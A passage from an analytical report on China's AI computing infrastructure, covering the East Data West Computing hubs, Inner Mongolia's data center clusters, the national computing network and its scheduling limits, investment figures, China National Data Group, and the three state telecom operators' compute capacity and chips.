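| PUE of new centers in hubs | 1.2 or less | 1.3 in Chongqing |
| Rack use in the west | Over 50% | 34 to 41% in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei |

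The rack-use figures date from May 2025, before much of the recent growth in demand for AI, and rack use may have improved since. CCPIT reports that the average PUE of ultra-large facilities nationwide was 1.34 at the end of 2025. That average includes older buildings, so it does not show whether new ones met the limit.

Investment is harder to judge because sources mix money spent with money promised. Sinocities counted announcements worth about 300 billion yuan, almost 75% of the planned 400 billion. Direct investment in the eight hubs had only just passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, according to the head of the National Data Administration, whom Hanso cites. The two counts may differ in scope, but the size of the gap suggests that many of the announced projects had not yet begun.

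To estimate the program's effects, 董, 董 and 马 (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, treated its launch as a natural experiment and used data on listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2023. They found that the program made companies, particularly large ones, use data more, and that it raised regional growth and lowered carbon intensity. Their main measure comes from language models that read the companies' annual reports, so it partly reflects what managers write, not only what their companies do. The data also end before most of China's present AI capacity existed.

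### Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia had 363 EFLOPS of computing capacity in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That is about a sixth of the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute that China reported for June 2026, if both figures use the same numerical precision. The comparison is rough because the regional figure probably includes some non-AI computing.

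Hohhot accounts for a large part of the region's compute. Lian reports that the city passed 125,000 PFLOPS during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, with AI compute making up 96%, or about 120 EFLOPS. Lian doesn't state the precision, but it is almost certainly FP16 or a lower precision. Reaching 120 EFLOPS would take about 121,000 H100s at FP16 but about 1.8 million at FP32, far more than one Chinese city could plausibly have. The city hopes to reach 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026, more than the whole region had in August.

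Geography explains much of Inner Mongolia's growth. The climate allows cooling with outside air for nearly ten months a year, and Xinhua reports a latency to Beijing of 5 milliseconds or less. On those figures, the region meets even the standard for data centers inside cities. It can therefore serve users in Beijing in real time, in addition to the backup and offline work assigned to it in the 2021 plan.

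Inner Mongolia's government added its own rules in *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024). New data centers with 3,000 standard racks or more should, in principle, go to the Horinger cluster, which has sites near Hohhot and in Ulanqab. At the official 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the threshold is 7.5 megawatts, so the rule covers almost any sizable AI data center. The document doesn't ban building elsewhere outright, but officials enforce the rule through informal instructions, known as "window guidance", and a company that builds elsewhere loses its claim to government support.

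An AI data center that costs at least 10 billion yuan and exceeds 10,000 PFLOPS can receive an allocation of new wind or solar capacity once it is running. In return, new centers have to keep their PUE below 1.2.

By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in the region, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, Xinhua reports. Xinhua doesn't explain who ranked the companies or whether the investment has been spent or only pledged, and a company that leases one hall may count the same as one that builds a campus. The figures therefore show that the region attracts private companies, but not what share of the chips they own.

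Private companies have or are building large computing sites in both Hohhot and Ulanqab. In 2024 Sinocities described Hohhot as a place for state telecom companies and national banks, and said Ulanqab had more private investment. But Lian's 2026 list of Hohhot's clusters with 10,000 or more chips begins with ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, and the private computing supplier Paratera. China Mobile's center at Horinger, which China Daily (2025) called the largest of its kind run by a telecom operator, has 6,700 PFLOPS, or about 5% of the city's total. In Ulanqab, DeepSeek and Z.ai are building very large data centers, according to China Money Network. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported that the private energy company Envision finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility there in August 2026.

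### Is capacity in a hub state-directed?

In 2024 a local planning committee approved the design of the first phase of ByteDance's site at Horinger: four data center buildings and a substation on about 12 hectares, with 100 megawatts for the racks (China Daily, *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot*, 2024). Officials thus had a say over the land, the buildings and the power supply, but they would need the owner's consent to change what runs there, as at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei.

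Planners sometimes influence the choice of chips as well. The 2024 action plan requires new centers to buy servers that meet energy-efficiency standards, and Chongqing's plan calls for exploring a cluster of at least 10,000 Chinese-designed chips. But Lian lists Hohhot's Volcano Engine and Paratera clusters separately from the "domestic" ones by Huawei and the chip designer Enflame, which suggests that the first group still uses at least some foreign chips.

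The owner of a data center still decides who uses it, which models it runs and which jobs it takes. Under the 2024 rules, even connecting to the Horinger cluster's monitoring and scheduling platform is voluntary. A company that connects can earn a bonus of 10% of its sales through the platform, up to 2 million yuan a year. That maximum is 0.02% of the cost of building a 10-billion-yuan data center. Officials would have no reason to pay companies to connect if being in a hub already gave them the right to assign jobs.

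Planners also can't guarantee that a center does the work they built the hub for. According to the telecom association that Hanso cites, overbuilding, technical problems and high costs meant that many western data centers often stored data instead of processing it. Chinese analysts nicknamed the result "East Data West Storage".

Some of the companies in the hubs would also be unlikely instruments of the Chinese state. Sinocities reports that Apple has data centers in Guizhou and Ulanqab, and Hanso lists Amazon's cloud business among the investors in Ningxia. Chinese law applies to all of these sites, and the state may have other kinds of power over them, but being in a hub doesn't let officials choose which jobs they run.

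Government planners also influence construction outside the hubs. Datong, in Shanxi province, is not in any of the ten clusters, but it has attracted some of the largest private data centers in the country. Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) approved a power connection for the second phase of a center there. The approval came a year after the "rigid constraint" on siting. The applicant was Volcano Cloud (Datong), whose name suggests that it belongs to ByteDance. The project's substation has two working transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each, enough for up to roughly 300 megawatts, or about three times the first phase at Horinger. Chongqing, which is part of a hub, supports building clusters of 10,000 chips or more in Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs.

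The hub map is therefore a poor measure of planned capacity. It includes sites that companies chose before the program existed, such as Alibaba's first center at Zhangbei, although local officials may have helped to attract them and later expansions came under the national rules. It leaves out sites like Datong, where the government still decided on the power connection. A stricter count would check each project and include capacity only if officials had changed its location, size or chips. The permits needed for such a count are scattered across city and provincial agencies, and they rarely show what the company would have built without government intervention.

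When a data center owner applies to expand, officials could ask for something in return for approval, such as using more Chinese chips or reserving capacity for local firms. No published hub rule gives officials the right to choose which computing jobs the owner runs, but an owner that expects to need their approval again has a reason to consider their requests.

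## The national computing network: connecting, monitoring and scheduling

The siting rules affect where data centers are built, and the national computing network is supposed to help decide which one runs a given job. Its planners want companies to buy computing power as they buy electricity, without knowing which plant supplies it. So far they have mainly built registers, marketplaces and a monitoring system, and there is little evidence that state-run platforms assign much work to privately owned chips.

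### One job, from registration to result

Suppose a company in Wuhan wants to adapt an AI model to X-ray images. It has 10 terabytes of images and needs 64 chips for three days. MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan sets out most of the steps the job would go through.

A data center owner first describes its capacity to a platform and receives an identifier, a code that records the owner, industry, location, type of computing and specification. One national node issues all the codes, according to Shanghai's notice *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), so platforms in different provinces can recognize the same cluster. Buyers can use the identifier to find the capacity, which still belongs to the owner.

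The government's China computing power platform then lists the capacity for sale. It has more than 2,000 computing products, according to Tao and Ma (2026) in *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. Suppliers join mainly to find customers. Lü Xiaochen, who manages an AI computing center in a mountain county in Hubei province, told Hubei Daily (2026) that customers used to be hard to find and that he expects the network to make his center more visible.

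When the Wuhan company places its order, a scheduler, the software that matches jobs with capacity, looks for sites with suitable chips free and checks the network routes to them. If the supplier has signed a standing agreement, the scheduler can place the job at once. Otherwise the platform works as a marketplace, and the supplier has to accept the order first.

The company then sends the images to the chosen site, along with its software, packaged to run on the chips there. Sending 10 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes a little over two hours, a small delay for a three-day job. When the job ends, the site sends back the results, the platform measures how much computing the company used, and the company pays. MIIT's plan calls for common rules on measurement, pricing and trading, and on how suppliers join and leave.

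Xia Lixue, head of the AI infrastructure start-up Infinigence, pointed out to Yang that tasks, data and results move through the network, while the computing power stays where it is. The network is therefore only loosely comparable to an electricity grid. A kilowatt-hour is the same wherever it comes from, but a job that runs on one cluster may fail on another.

### The nodes and the companies that run them

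MIIT calls its structure "1+M+N", meaning one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. The national node issues identifiers, monitors the system and publishes market information. In February 2026 the ministry invited applications for regional and industry nodes (李, 2026). Regional nodes register capacity, connect platforms and support scheduling and monitoring. Industry nodes gather capacity for one sector, sell it as a market service and connect to a regional node.

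The ministry published a list of 17 regional nodes on August 28, 2026. State-owned companies have leading roles in several of them. The local branches of the three state-owned operators will run the Guizhou node with the provincial power grid company, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). In Shaanxi, a provincial data company applied with the local branch of China Telecom and another firm, 苏 (2026) reported.

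In mid-October, with the list already out, Hubei Daily reported that the central government had not yet issued detailed rules or supporting policies for regional nodes. By then, Hubei's platform had reached preliminary understandings with Jiangxi, Hunan and Henan provinces and signed agreements with six of the eight hubs.

The first industry nodes followed in November. MIIT chose 38 of 245 consortia, which together included more than 400 companies, according to *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布* (朱 and 李, 2026). The winners still have to build most of what they proposed. China Southern Power Grid leads the node for its industry, with China Telecom and a state-owned power company as partners, and aims to complete it in 2027.

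Private companies can also run industry nodes. Range, a private data center operator, has the node for makers of smart consumer devices (米, 2026, *河北3个行业节点入选！首批国家算力互联互通行业节点创建培育名单发布*). Shanghai's rules for applicants require the builder to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan and the operator to have a telecom license, but don't require state ownership.

A company that runs a node doesn't necessarily own the chips behind it, but it can see who is buying and may be able to decide how suppliers rank in a search. This influence could help a company like China Telecom, which sells computing power itself.

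### Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net

China Computing Net (C2NET) is an older attempt at a national network, meant to join AI computing centers, data center clusters and supercomputers into one grid. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up in 2018, leads the project with Huawei. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* explains that C2NET combines different kinds of chips, which is useful because China can't buy enough of the best ones. Huawei used the laboratory's infrastructure to develop its PanGu language models.

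C2NET is one of several overlapping networks. The planners also promote a "supercomputing internet", whose core site in Zhengzhou runs 60,000 Chinese AI chips, according to 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. Provinces and telecom operators have their own scheduling platforms. In its plan, MIIT asks all of them, including C2NET, to adopt common standards. MERICS warned early on that rivalry between agencies could make investment fragmented and wasteful, and the number of platforms suggests that the risk was real.

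China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a three-stage timetable that the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, presented in July 2026. The first stage, about 70% complete, is to list the country's computing resources in a single database that updates in real time. The second, over the next five years, is to coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that already cooperate. Jobs would move freely between providers only in the third stage, which Gao thinks could take one or two decades.

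MIIT wants to connect most of the country's public computing capacity through common standards by 2028, much earlier than Gao's date, but those standards only make it possible to send a job elsewhere. Gao is talking about a network that routinely sends jobs elsewhere, and as the head of C2NET he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

In MIIT's plan, "public computing resources" probably means capacity that an owner offers to outside customers, as in "public cloud", not capacity that the government owns. The plan doesn't define the term, but one goal for 2026 is to connect the public computing resources of the country's leading computing companies, and MIIT expects cloud providers and data center companies to take part alongside the telecom operators.

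On that reading, the chips that Alibaba rents out through its cloud business would count, but not those it keeps for training its own Qwen models. Cloud companies move chips between the two uses as demand changes, so the distinction would be hard to enforce. Unless MIIT defines the term, the owners will in practice have considerable influence over how much of their capacity counts as public.

The strictest rule is MIIT's January 2026 order, reported by 央视新闻 (2026), to set up automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions and at "key computing companies", in two batches, by the end of the year. Automated systems can update capacity figures continually, whereas a census form, like the one companies filled in for Shanghai in 2025, records capacity on a single date. The report doesn't name the key companies or mention a penalty for refusing, but firms that depend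 on MIIT for their telecom licenses have good reason to comply.

In September the ministry announced that it had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Two months earlier, Gao had said that only about 70% of the country's computing resources were in the live database. Either the work went quickly over the summer, or "nationwide" means that the monitoring covers every province but not every chip.

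Connecting to the network is mostly voluntary. MIIT's plan "encourages" suppliers to open their systems to outside queries and to adopt common interfaces. It is firmer on security, requiring companies to follow national rules on protecting networks and data.

Suppliers can choose whether to join Shanghai's computing partnership, but those that join take on obligations. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and telecom regulator invited companies to become partners of the city's two computing platforms (*关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). Applicants had to promise to connect to the platforms, report the type and amount of their capacity, include it in the platforms' scheduling system and provide a stable service to users in the city. The partnership is to last at least a year in principle. In return, the city offers introductions to customers and, for partners that do well, policy support or money.

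The notice doesn't set a minimum share of capacity that a supplier must connect, so a large cloud company could presumably join with a small part of its chips. It also doesn't specify whether a supplier can turn down individual jobs. If suppliers can, their capacity is connected but not scheduled in the strict sense.

Nothing in these documents lets officials order a private owner to stop its own work and run something else. MIIT's plan calls for emergency plans and drills, but these are meant to keep the platforms running when something breaks. At a briefing in June 2026, the NDRC said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. A state-run platform's power over private chips therefore comes from its contracts with suppliers, unless the state invokes the mobilization law or puts informal pressure on the owner.

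### Why distance and mixed chips limit scheduling

Network latency is no longer the main obstacle for most computing jobs. 杨 reports that data now take 20 milliseconds or less to travel between any two hubs, or from any province to the hubs. The one-way trip from Ulanqab to Beijing takes 2.1 milliseconds.

Moving large amounts of data is harder. Dowson Tong of Tencent gave Yang the example of chips in the north and data in the south, where the distance wastes a lot of resources. But prices are falling. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang told the newspaper that a 100-gigabit-per-second line between Jinan and Beijing might have cost more than a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. That is 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a year for each gigabit per second, while Hanso gives 160,000 yuan a month. The two men must be describing different services, and a planner who used the wrong price would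 badly misjudge which jobs are worth moving.

The variety of chips also makes scheduling harder. According to Xia, China's computing centers use more than ten kinds of AI chip, each with its own software, programming tools and ways of exchanging data. A program written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's until engineers adapt it, and it may then run more slowly. So if a scheduler finds 64 idle chips, the customer may not be able to use all of them.

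Tong thinks clusters of mixed chips are especially hard to schedule as a whole. Even within Tencent, it is difficult to match model training, answering users, labeling data and processing video to the right machines. One stage of a job may need fast chips and the next fast storage. He agrees that scheduling matters when chips are scarce, but advises each company to get more out of the chips it has. Tencent has an interest in that conclusion because it would rather not share its machines. Still, the technical problem he describes is real, and Tencent is better placed to solve it than a provincial platform because it owns its machines and knows its own jobs.

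#### Large training runs

Training a large model across several distant sites is the hardest case. During training, each group of chips works through part of the data and calculates a small correction to every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. The groups then combine their corrections before the next round. For a model with one trillion parameters, a full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 16 trillion bits. A line running at 400 gigabits per second, the speed planners want between hubs, takes 40 seconds to carry that much data. In many H100 clusters, every chip has its own connection that fast.

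If the training takes 100,000 rounds, sending the corrections would take 46 days in total. The chips could do some work during the transfers, but when a round of calculation lasts only a few seconds, they would spend most of their time waiting. Splitting one copy of the model between two sites is worse, because the chips have to exchange results many times within each round, and even delays of 20 milliseconds add up. Using a mix of chips also slows the work, since the fast ones wait for the slow ones at the end of each round.

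Engineers can compress the corrections or combine them less often, which cuts traffic but may make the model learn less well. China has a strong reason to try training across sites, because it can't make enough powerful chips for very large clusters. Fang argues that linking scattered sites can support large-scale training. The aim in MIIT's plan is to train models of up to 10 trillion parameters on clusters of as many as 100,000 mixed chips, though such a cluster could be at one site. Huawei says its optical equipment keeps more than 98% of computing efficiency over long distances. That figure comes from a trade fair and means little without the workload and the distance. Peng Cheng Laboratory is developing new long-distance fiber lines with the telecom operators, and its demonstration project passed an expert review in 2026.

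These limits also affect the state's power. A government that could assign jobs to 1,000 chips at each of 50 sites would not have the equivalent of one 50,000-chip cluster. It could run many small jobs or serve finished models to many users, but to train a leading model it would still need the cooperation of someone with a very large cluster in one place.

### How much capacity the network schedules

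No published figure shows how much AI compute state-run platforms can assign jobs to without asking the owner again. There seems to be no national count of the jobs that platforms have placed either. The available numbers measure other things, though official language often makes them sound like measures of scheduling.

| Reported figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% of China's computing resources | July 2026 | Capacity in a live national database |
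| 117 EFLOPS from 136 providers | December 2025 | Capacity connected to the national platform |
| Over 30 EFLOPS in 54 pools | November 2026 | Capacity connected to a platform in Xiong'an |
| 75 EFLOPS | October 2026 | Work from Beijing running in Ulanqab |
| 100 EFLOPS | Target for 2027 | Capacity that Chongqing wants to be able to schedule |

The sources don't state the numerical precision of these figures. If CAICT's 117 EFLOPS is measured at the same precision as the official national total for the same month, 1,590 EFLOPS, the national platform had connected about 7% of the country's AI compute. The true share may be lower, because some of the 117 EFLOPS may be ordinary computing. Differences in date and definition can't fully explain the gap between the roughly 70% monitored and the 7% connected. The scheduled share should be even smaller.

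Figures on actual use are rare, but the Xiong'an platform has handled trades worth more than 900 million yuan in total, according to 米. Jiuzhang charges small customers 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 teraFLOPS, according to 杨. At that price, renting the platform's whole 30 EFLOPS would cost about 1.7 million yuan an hour, and 900 million yuan would pay for 22 days. Bulk buyers surely pay less, so the platform may have sold several times as much computing. Even so, most of the connected capacity has probably been idle or used for work from outside the platform.

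The Ulanqab figure is the easiest to mistake for evidence of state scheduling. Tao and Ma write that 75,000 of the city's 190,000 PFLOPS of operating capacity handle computing work from Beijing, and they name ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu among the companies whose models are trained there. These companies chose Ulanqab for its cheap power and short line to Beijing. Tao and Ma don't suggest that a state-run platform sent their jobs there.

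Chongqing's targets also need careful reading, because the city's 2025 draft plan marked its yearly goals as cumulative. A cumulative total can keep rising even if the platform places no jobs in a given year.

### The 2026 plans and the disputed 2 trillion yuan

The "six networks" framework of April 2026 covers water, power, computing, communications, underground city pipes and logistics. On July 31 an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission was drawing up a special plan or implementation scheme for each network. He also cited an outside estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030. Companies are to provide most of the money, which he said would leave a great deal of room for private investment, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026).

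MIIT followed in September with its own five-year plan for the information and communications sector. China Daily reports a cumulative investment of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure by the end of 2030 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute. The country had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, so capacity would have to grow by about 40% a year to meet the target, if both figures use the same precision. Capacity grew by 177% in the year to June, so China could reach the target well before 2030 even if growth slows sharply.

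Before either announcement, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) had suggested a much larger role for the state. It reported on June 9 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. One of its unnamed sources said state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centers and make sure they were connected.

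The consultancy Trivium replied the next day in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had given the same sum in January 2025, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT published guidelines for national data infrastructure. The officials projected that the construction would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also considers the sum small, at about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the largest US cloud companies were set to invest in 2026 alone.

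Trivium is right about the number, and the older announcement shows that it is a projection of the total investment the program will attract from every source, not a government budget. The guidelines were also about data infrastructure, which includes systems for sharing and trading data as well as data centers. But Trivium's reply doesn't address the claim that matters most for the state's share, which is that state firms would run most of the new centers. That claim rests on one anonymous source.

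Several official sums are now in circulation, and two unrelated ones happen to be 2 trillion yuan.

| Sum | Who gave it, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | Officials, January 2025 | Investment driven by national data infrastructure, over five years |
| 2 trillion yuan | Bloomberg's sources, June 2026 | Data centers across the country, over five years |
| 4 trillion yuan | Outside estimate cited by the NDRC, July 2026 | New direct investment in the computing network, 2026 to 2030 |
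| 3.8 trillion yuan | MIIT, September 2026 | Information infrastructure, by the end of 2030 |
| 2 trillion yuan a year | SASAC, September 2026, in a headline from Yicai | Investment related to all six networks |

The NDRC's statement that companies will do most of the investing also leaves ownership open, because those companies could include state-owned ones such as China Mobile. Recent spending suggests that the private share will be large. China Mobile put 15.6 billion yuan into its computing network in the first half of 2026, according to 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). Tencent's capital spending, mainly on data centers and GPU clusters, was 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone. If state firms are to run most of the new data centers, either their spending has to rise very quickly or they will have to host chips that private companies own.

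#### What the government has adopted since

As of early December 2026, the government seems not to have published the special plan for the computing network that Jiang had promised. Two broader plans call for faster construction of the network: the Party cybersecurity commission's informatization plan to 2030, which Yicai reported on in October, and the National Data Administration's digital economy action plan of November 24.

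The most concrete step came two days later, in a plan for another of the six networks, the new communications network. MIIT, the internet regulator and the NDRC issued the plan, which includes a single national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power, according to Yicai's November report. It also provides for high-quality transmission lines and a campaign to give users access to computing within milliseconds.

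A single national scheduling platform could eventually give the central government a much more direct way to assign jobs. According to Yicai's summary, the platform is meant to match supply with demand and connect resources through common standards. The summary mentions no duty for private owners to accept work. Whether the platform increases the state's share of scheduled capacity will depend on the terms suppliers sign, which the agencies have not yet published.

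### China National Data Group

On October 20, 2026, the government opened China National Data Group, a centrally owned company in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing. Ministries, provinces and state companies hold large amounts of data that they rarely share, and the group is supposed to turn this data into products, including training data for AI models.

The state owns all of the National Data Group. According to Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, SASAC holds 20% of the company's 30 billion yuan of registered capital, the three telecom operators hold 15% each, the two national power grid companies hold 12.5% each, and a Xiong'an company holds 10%. The chairman, Jian Qin, previously managed China Unicom, and the general manager, Chen Ronghui, helped lead the National Data Administration. Stokols writes that the administration sets policy and the company carries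 it out in the market.

The choice of shareholders has led to speculation that the group may have a role in computing. Sun Yi, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026) that the operators' networks and clouds, together with the grid companies' electricity, form a complete chain from data through computing to energy. One of the group's official tasks is to lead efforts to connect data infrastructure, which could grow to include scheduling.

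For now the group adds little to the state's AI compute. Its registered capital is less than Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter, and the government has announced no large purchase of chips for it. Its shareholders keep their own data centers, so including them in the group's total as well would count the same chips twice. The group's data may give it more influence than hardware would. A company that controls valuable government data could require developers to process it on particular platforms, and private firms might then connect their capacity without being ordered to.

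## The data centers of the three state-owned telecom operators

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom together own 45% of the National Data Group, but they keep their data centers outside it. These data centers probably hold the largest block of AI compute that belongs to China's central government. The operators' published compute totals mix chips they own with chips they rent or connect to their platforms. Their buildings also house chips that belong to customers.

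### From SASAC to the data centers

SASAC represents the state as owner of the three operators' parent groups, and each parent controls a listed company whose subsidiaries run the data centers. China Mobile has the simplest ownership chain. At the end of June 2026, its parent held about 68.67% of the listed company through holding companies in Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, and public investors held the rest, according to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026).

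The state's stake in China Unicom is harder to calculate. The shareholding chart in China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* shows that the parent owns 26.4% of the Hong Kong-listed company through one subsidiary. Another 53.5% belongs to a holding company, which the parent shares with a second listed company, in Shanghai. The parent has 17.9% of the holding company and the Shanghai company has 82.1%. The parent owns only 36.5% of the Shanghai company, and strategic investors, employees and the public own the rest. The parent's look-through share of the Hong Kong company is therefore:

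26.4% + 53.5% × (17.9% + 82.1% × 36.5%) ≈ 52%

The state's full share may be higher, since some of the strategic investors may also be state-owned. The parent leads every company in the chain, so control doesn't depend on the exact share.

In practice the Communist Party's personnel department selects the top leaders of the largest central state companies, including the operators. The operators' parent companies can then use their votes to put these people on the listed companies' boards, and outside shareholders have little say. In September 2025 China Mobile's chairman was Yang Jie and its general manager was He Biao. A year later Chen Zhongyue and Chen Yangfan had those jobs. The state also moves managers between companies, as when Jian Qin, a former China Unicom executive, became chairman of the National Data Group.

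### Owned, rented and connected capacity

China Mobile reports 112.7 EFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 for June 2026, including rented capacity, according to a footnote. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports 70.8 EFLOPS that the company owns, and more than 118.8 EFLOPS including capacity "accessed" through its Xirang platform. China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives a single figure of more than 45 EFLOPS.

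The table also includes earlier figures from the companies and from Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025). The rented and accessed rows show total capacity minus owned capacity.

| AI compute, in EFLOPS | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, self-built | 33.3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| China Mobile, rented | 28 | Unknown | Unknown |
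| China Mobile, total | 61.3 | 92.5 | 112.7 |
| China Telecom, owned | 43 | 46 | 70.8 |
| China Telecom, accessed | 34 | 45 | About 48 |
| China Telecom, total | 77 | 91 | Over 118.8 |
| China Unicom, total | 30 | 45 | Over 45 |

China Telecom and China Unicom don't state the precision of their figures, but it is probably FP16 as well. China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS would require more than a million H100s at FP32 but about 72,000 at FP16, and the lower number fits better with the four 10,000-GPU clusters the company describes. The 77 EFLOPS for mid-2025 may include some ordinary computing, because China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) calls it simply "computing power".

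Rented capacity gives an operator more control than accessed capacity. China Telecom's accessed capacity belongs to partners who have connected it to Xirang, and some of it may belong to customers, because the platform also helps customers manage their own machines. China Telecom can assign work to this capacity only where the owners have agreed in advance.

Published totals for the three operators depend heavily on which capacity they include. Wallstreetcn put their combined AI compute at more than 100 EFLOPS in mid-2025. Adding China Mobile's self-built capacity, China Telecom's owned capacity and China Unicom's total gives 106 EFLOPS. Using the largest figure for each company gives 168 EFLOPS, but this sum may count some chips twice if one operator has connected capacity that another owns or rents.

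The biggest gap in these numbers is how much of its capacity China Mobile now owns. If the self-built share was still 54% in June 2026, as it was a year earlier, the company owned about 61 EFLOPS. But it may have relied more on renting since then. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) reports that China Mobile had 29.2 EFLOPS of self-built capacity at the end of 2024 and planned to have just over 34 by the end of 2025. If it only just met that target, rented chips made up more than 60% of its total at that point. A cautious estimate of its self-built capacity in mid-2026 is 33 to 61 EFLOPS, though the true figure could be higher if the company has built much faster this year.

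China Telecom, by contrast, added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own computing capacity in the first half of 2026, compared with 3 EFLOPS in the previous six months. China Unicom reported almost no growth in capacity over the same half-year, although its investment in computing rose by more than 80%. Some of the equipment it paid for may not be running yet.

### Chip suppliers

The operators used to buy a mix of foreign and Chinese chips. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* describes an early China Mobile center with nearly 4,000 AI chips, of which only a third were Chinese.

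By 2025 the balance had shifted. Wallstreetcn reports that China Mobile's tender for servers to run trained AI models was worth more than 5 billion yuan. About 3.4 billion yuan was for servers that use CANN, the software platform for Huawei's Ascend chips, and about 1.7 billion was for servers that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform. The CUDA category may include servers with Chinese chips designed to be compatible with CUDA. ZTE, H3C and Inspur won the CUDA contracts. Huawei's partners won the rest, including Henan Kunlun, with about 837 million yuan.

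The operators also use Chinese suppliers other than Huawei. According to MLex, China Mobile uses chips from Biren at its center in Hohhot, and Cambricon helped to build its center in Harbin. A data center in Xining, Qinghai province, uses chips from Alibaba's T-Head and several smaller designers. It probably belongs to China Unicom, since Wallstreetcn lists a large AI center in Qinghai among that company's sites, although MLex attributes it to China Telecom.

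China Mobile plans to build a national network of 100,000 Chinese AI chips with more than 100 EFLOPS by 2028. That is about 1 PFLOPS per chip, roughly the speed of an H100 if the plan counts at FP16. The operators are also starting to invest in their suppliers. China Telecom has invested in the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX, and China Daily reports that China Mobile intends to invest more in AI and chip companies. An operator that owns shares in a chip designer has a financial reason to buy its products, in addition to any political one.

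### Use, investment and revenue

| First half of 2026 | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use | Over 90% of AI compute in service | 94% of AI compute | Over 74% of cabinets |
| Investment in computing | 15.6 billion yuan | Unknown; 32.4 billion yuan in all capital spending | About 8.9 billion yuan |
| Main computing revenue | 52.9 billion yuan, up 14% | 61.8 billion yuan (cloud), up 7.8% | 41.9 billion yuan, up 13% |
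| Change in net profit | Down 6.3% | Down 14.9% | Down 34.6% |

The revenue figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each defines computing differently. China Mobile includes an online storage service for consumers, and China Unicom includes software applications. AI compute is still a small business. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from it in six months, more than twice as much as a year earlier but only about 1% of the revenue from its main businesses. China Telecom's revenue from AI compute nearly doubled.

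China Mobile and China Unicom together invested about 24.5 billion yuan in computing in half a year, less than half of Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter alone.

#### Doubts about how well the operators use their chips

The two largest operators have use rates above 90%, so they appear to have almost no idle AI chips. But *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* cites Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said, without giving figures, that the operators' AI data centers are less fully used than those of competitors with Nvidia chips, because customers find it slow and complicated to move their work from CUDA to Chinese systems.

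Yang and the companies could both be right, depending on what counts as use. A chip that a customer has reserved counts as used in a sales report even if it is idle most of the day for lack of data. China Mobile's figure also covers only resources "in service", which excludes any chips it has installed but not yet put into operation.

Revenue offers a rough check on the use rate. China Mobile had about 103 EFLOPS on average during the first half of 2026, so it earned roughly 52 million yuan per EFLOPS from AI compute services. At the price Jiuzhang charges small customers, renting out one EFLOPS around the clock for six months would bring in about 250 million yuan, nearly five times as much. Large customers pay less, and China Mobile uses some of its chips for its own Jiutian models, which may bring in little money. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that a use rate above 90% doesn't mean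 customers are paying normal market prices for 90% of the capacity.

When the operators began to develop their own large models, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS argued that this could waste scarce computing power, since private companies had been much better at cloud services. The operators have continued with their models, but they have also become stronger competitors in the cloud. China Mobile ranked among China's top three public cloud providers for the first time in the second half of 2025, according to the research firm IDC. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance, told the Securities Times that the operators' real strengths are storage, computing and networks. He expects them to do better by renting chips to other companies than by trying to build the best models.

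### The operators as landlords

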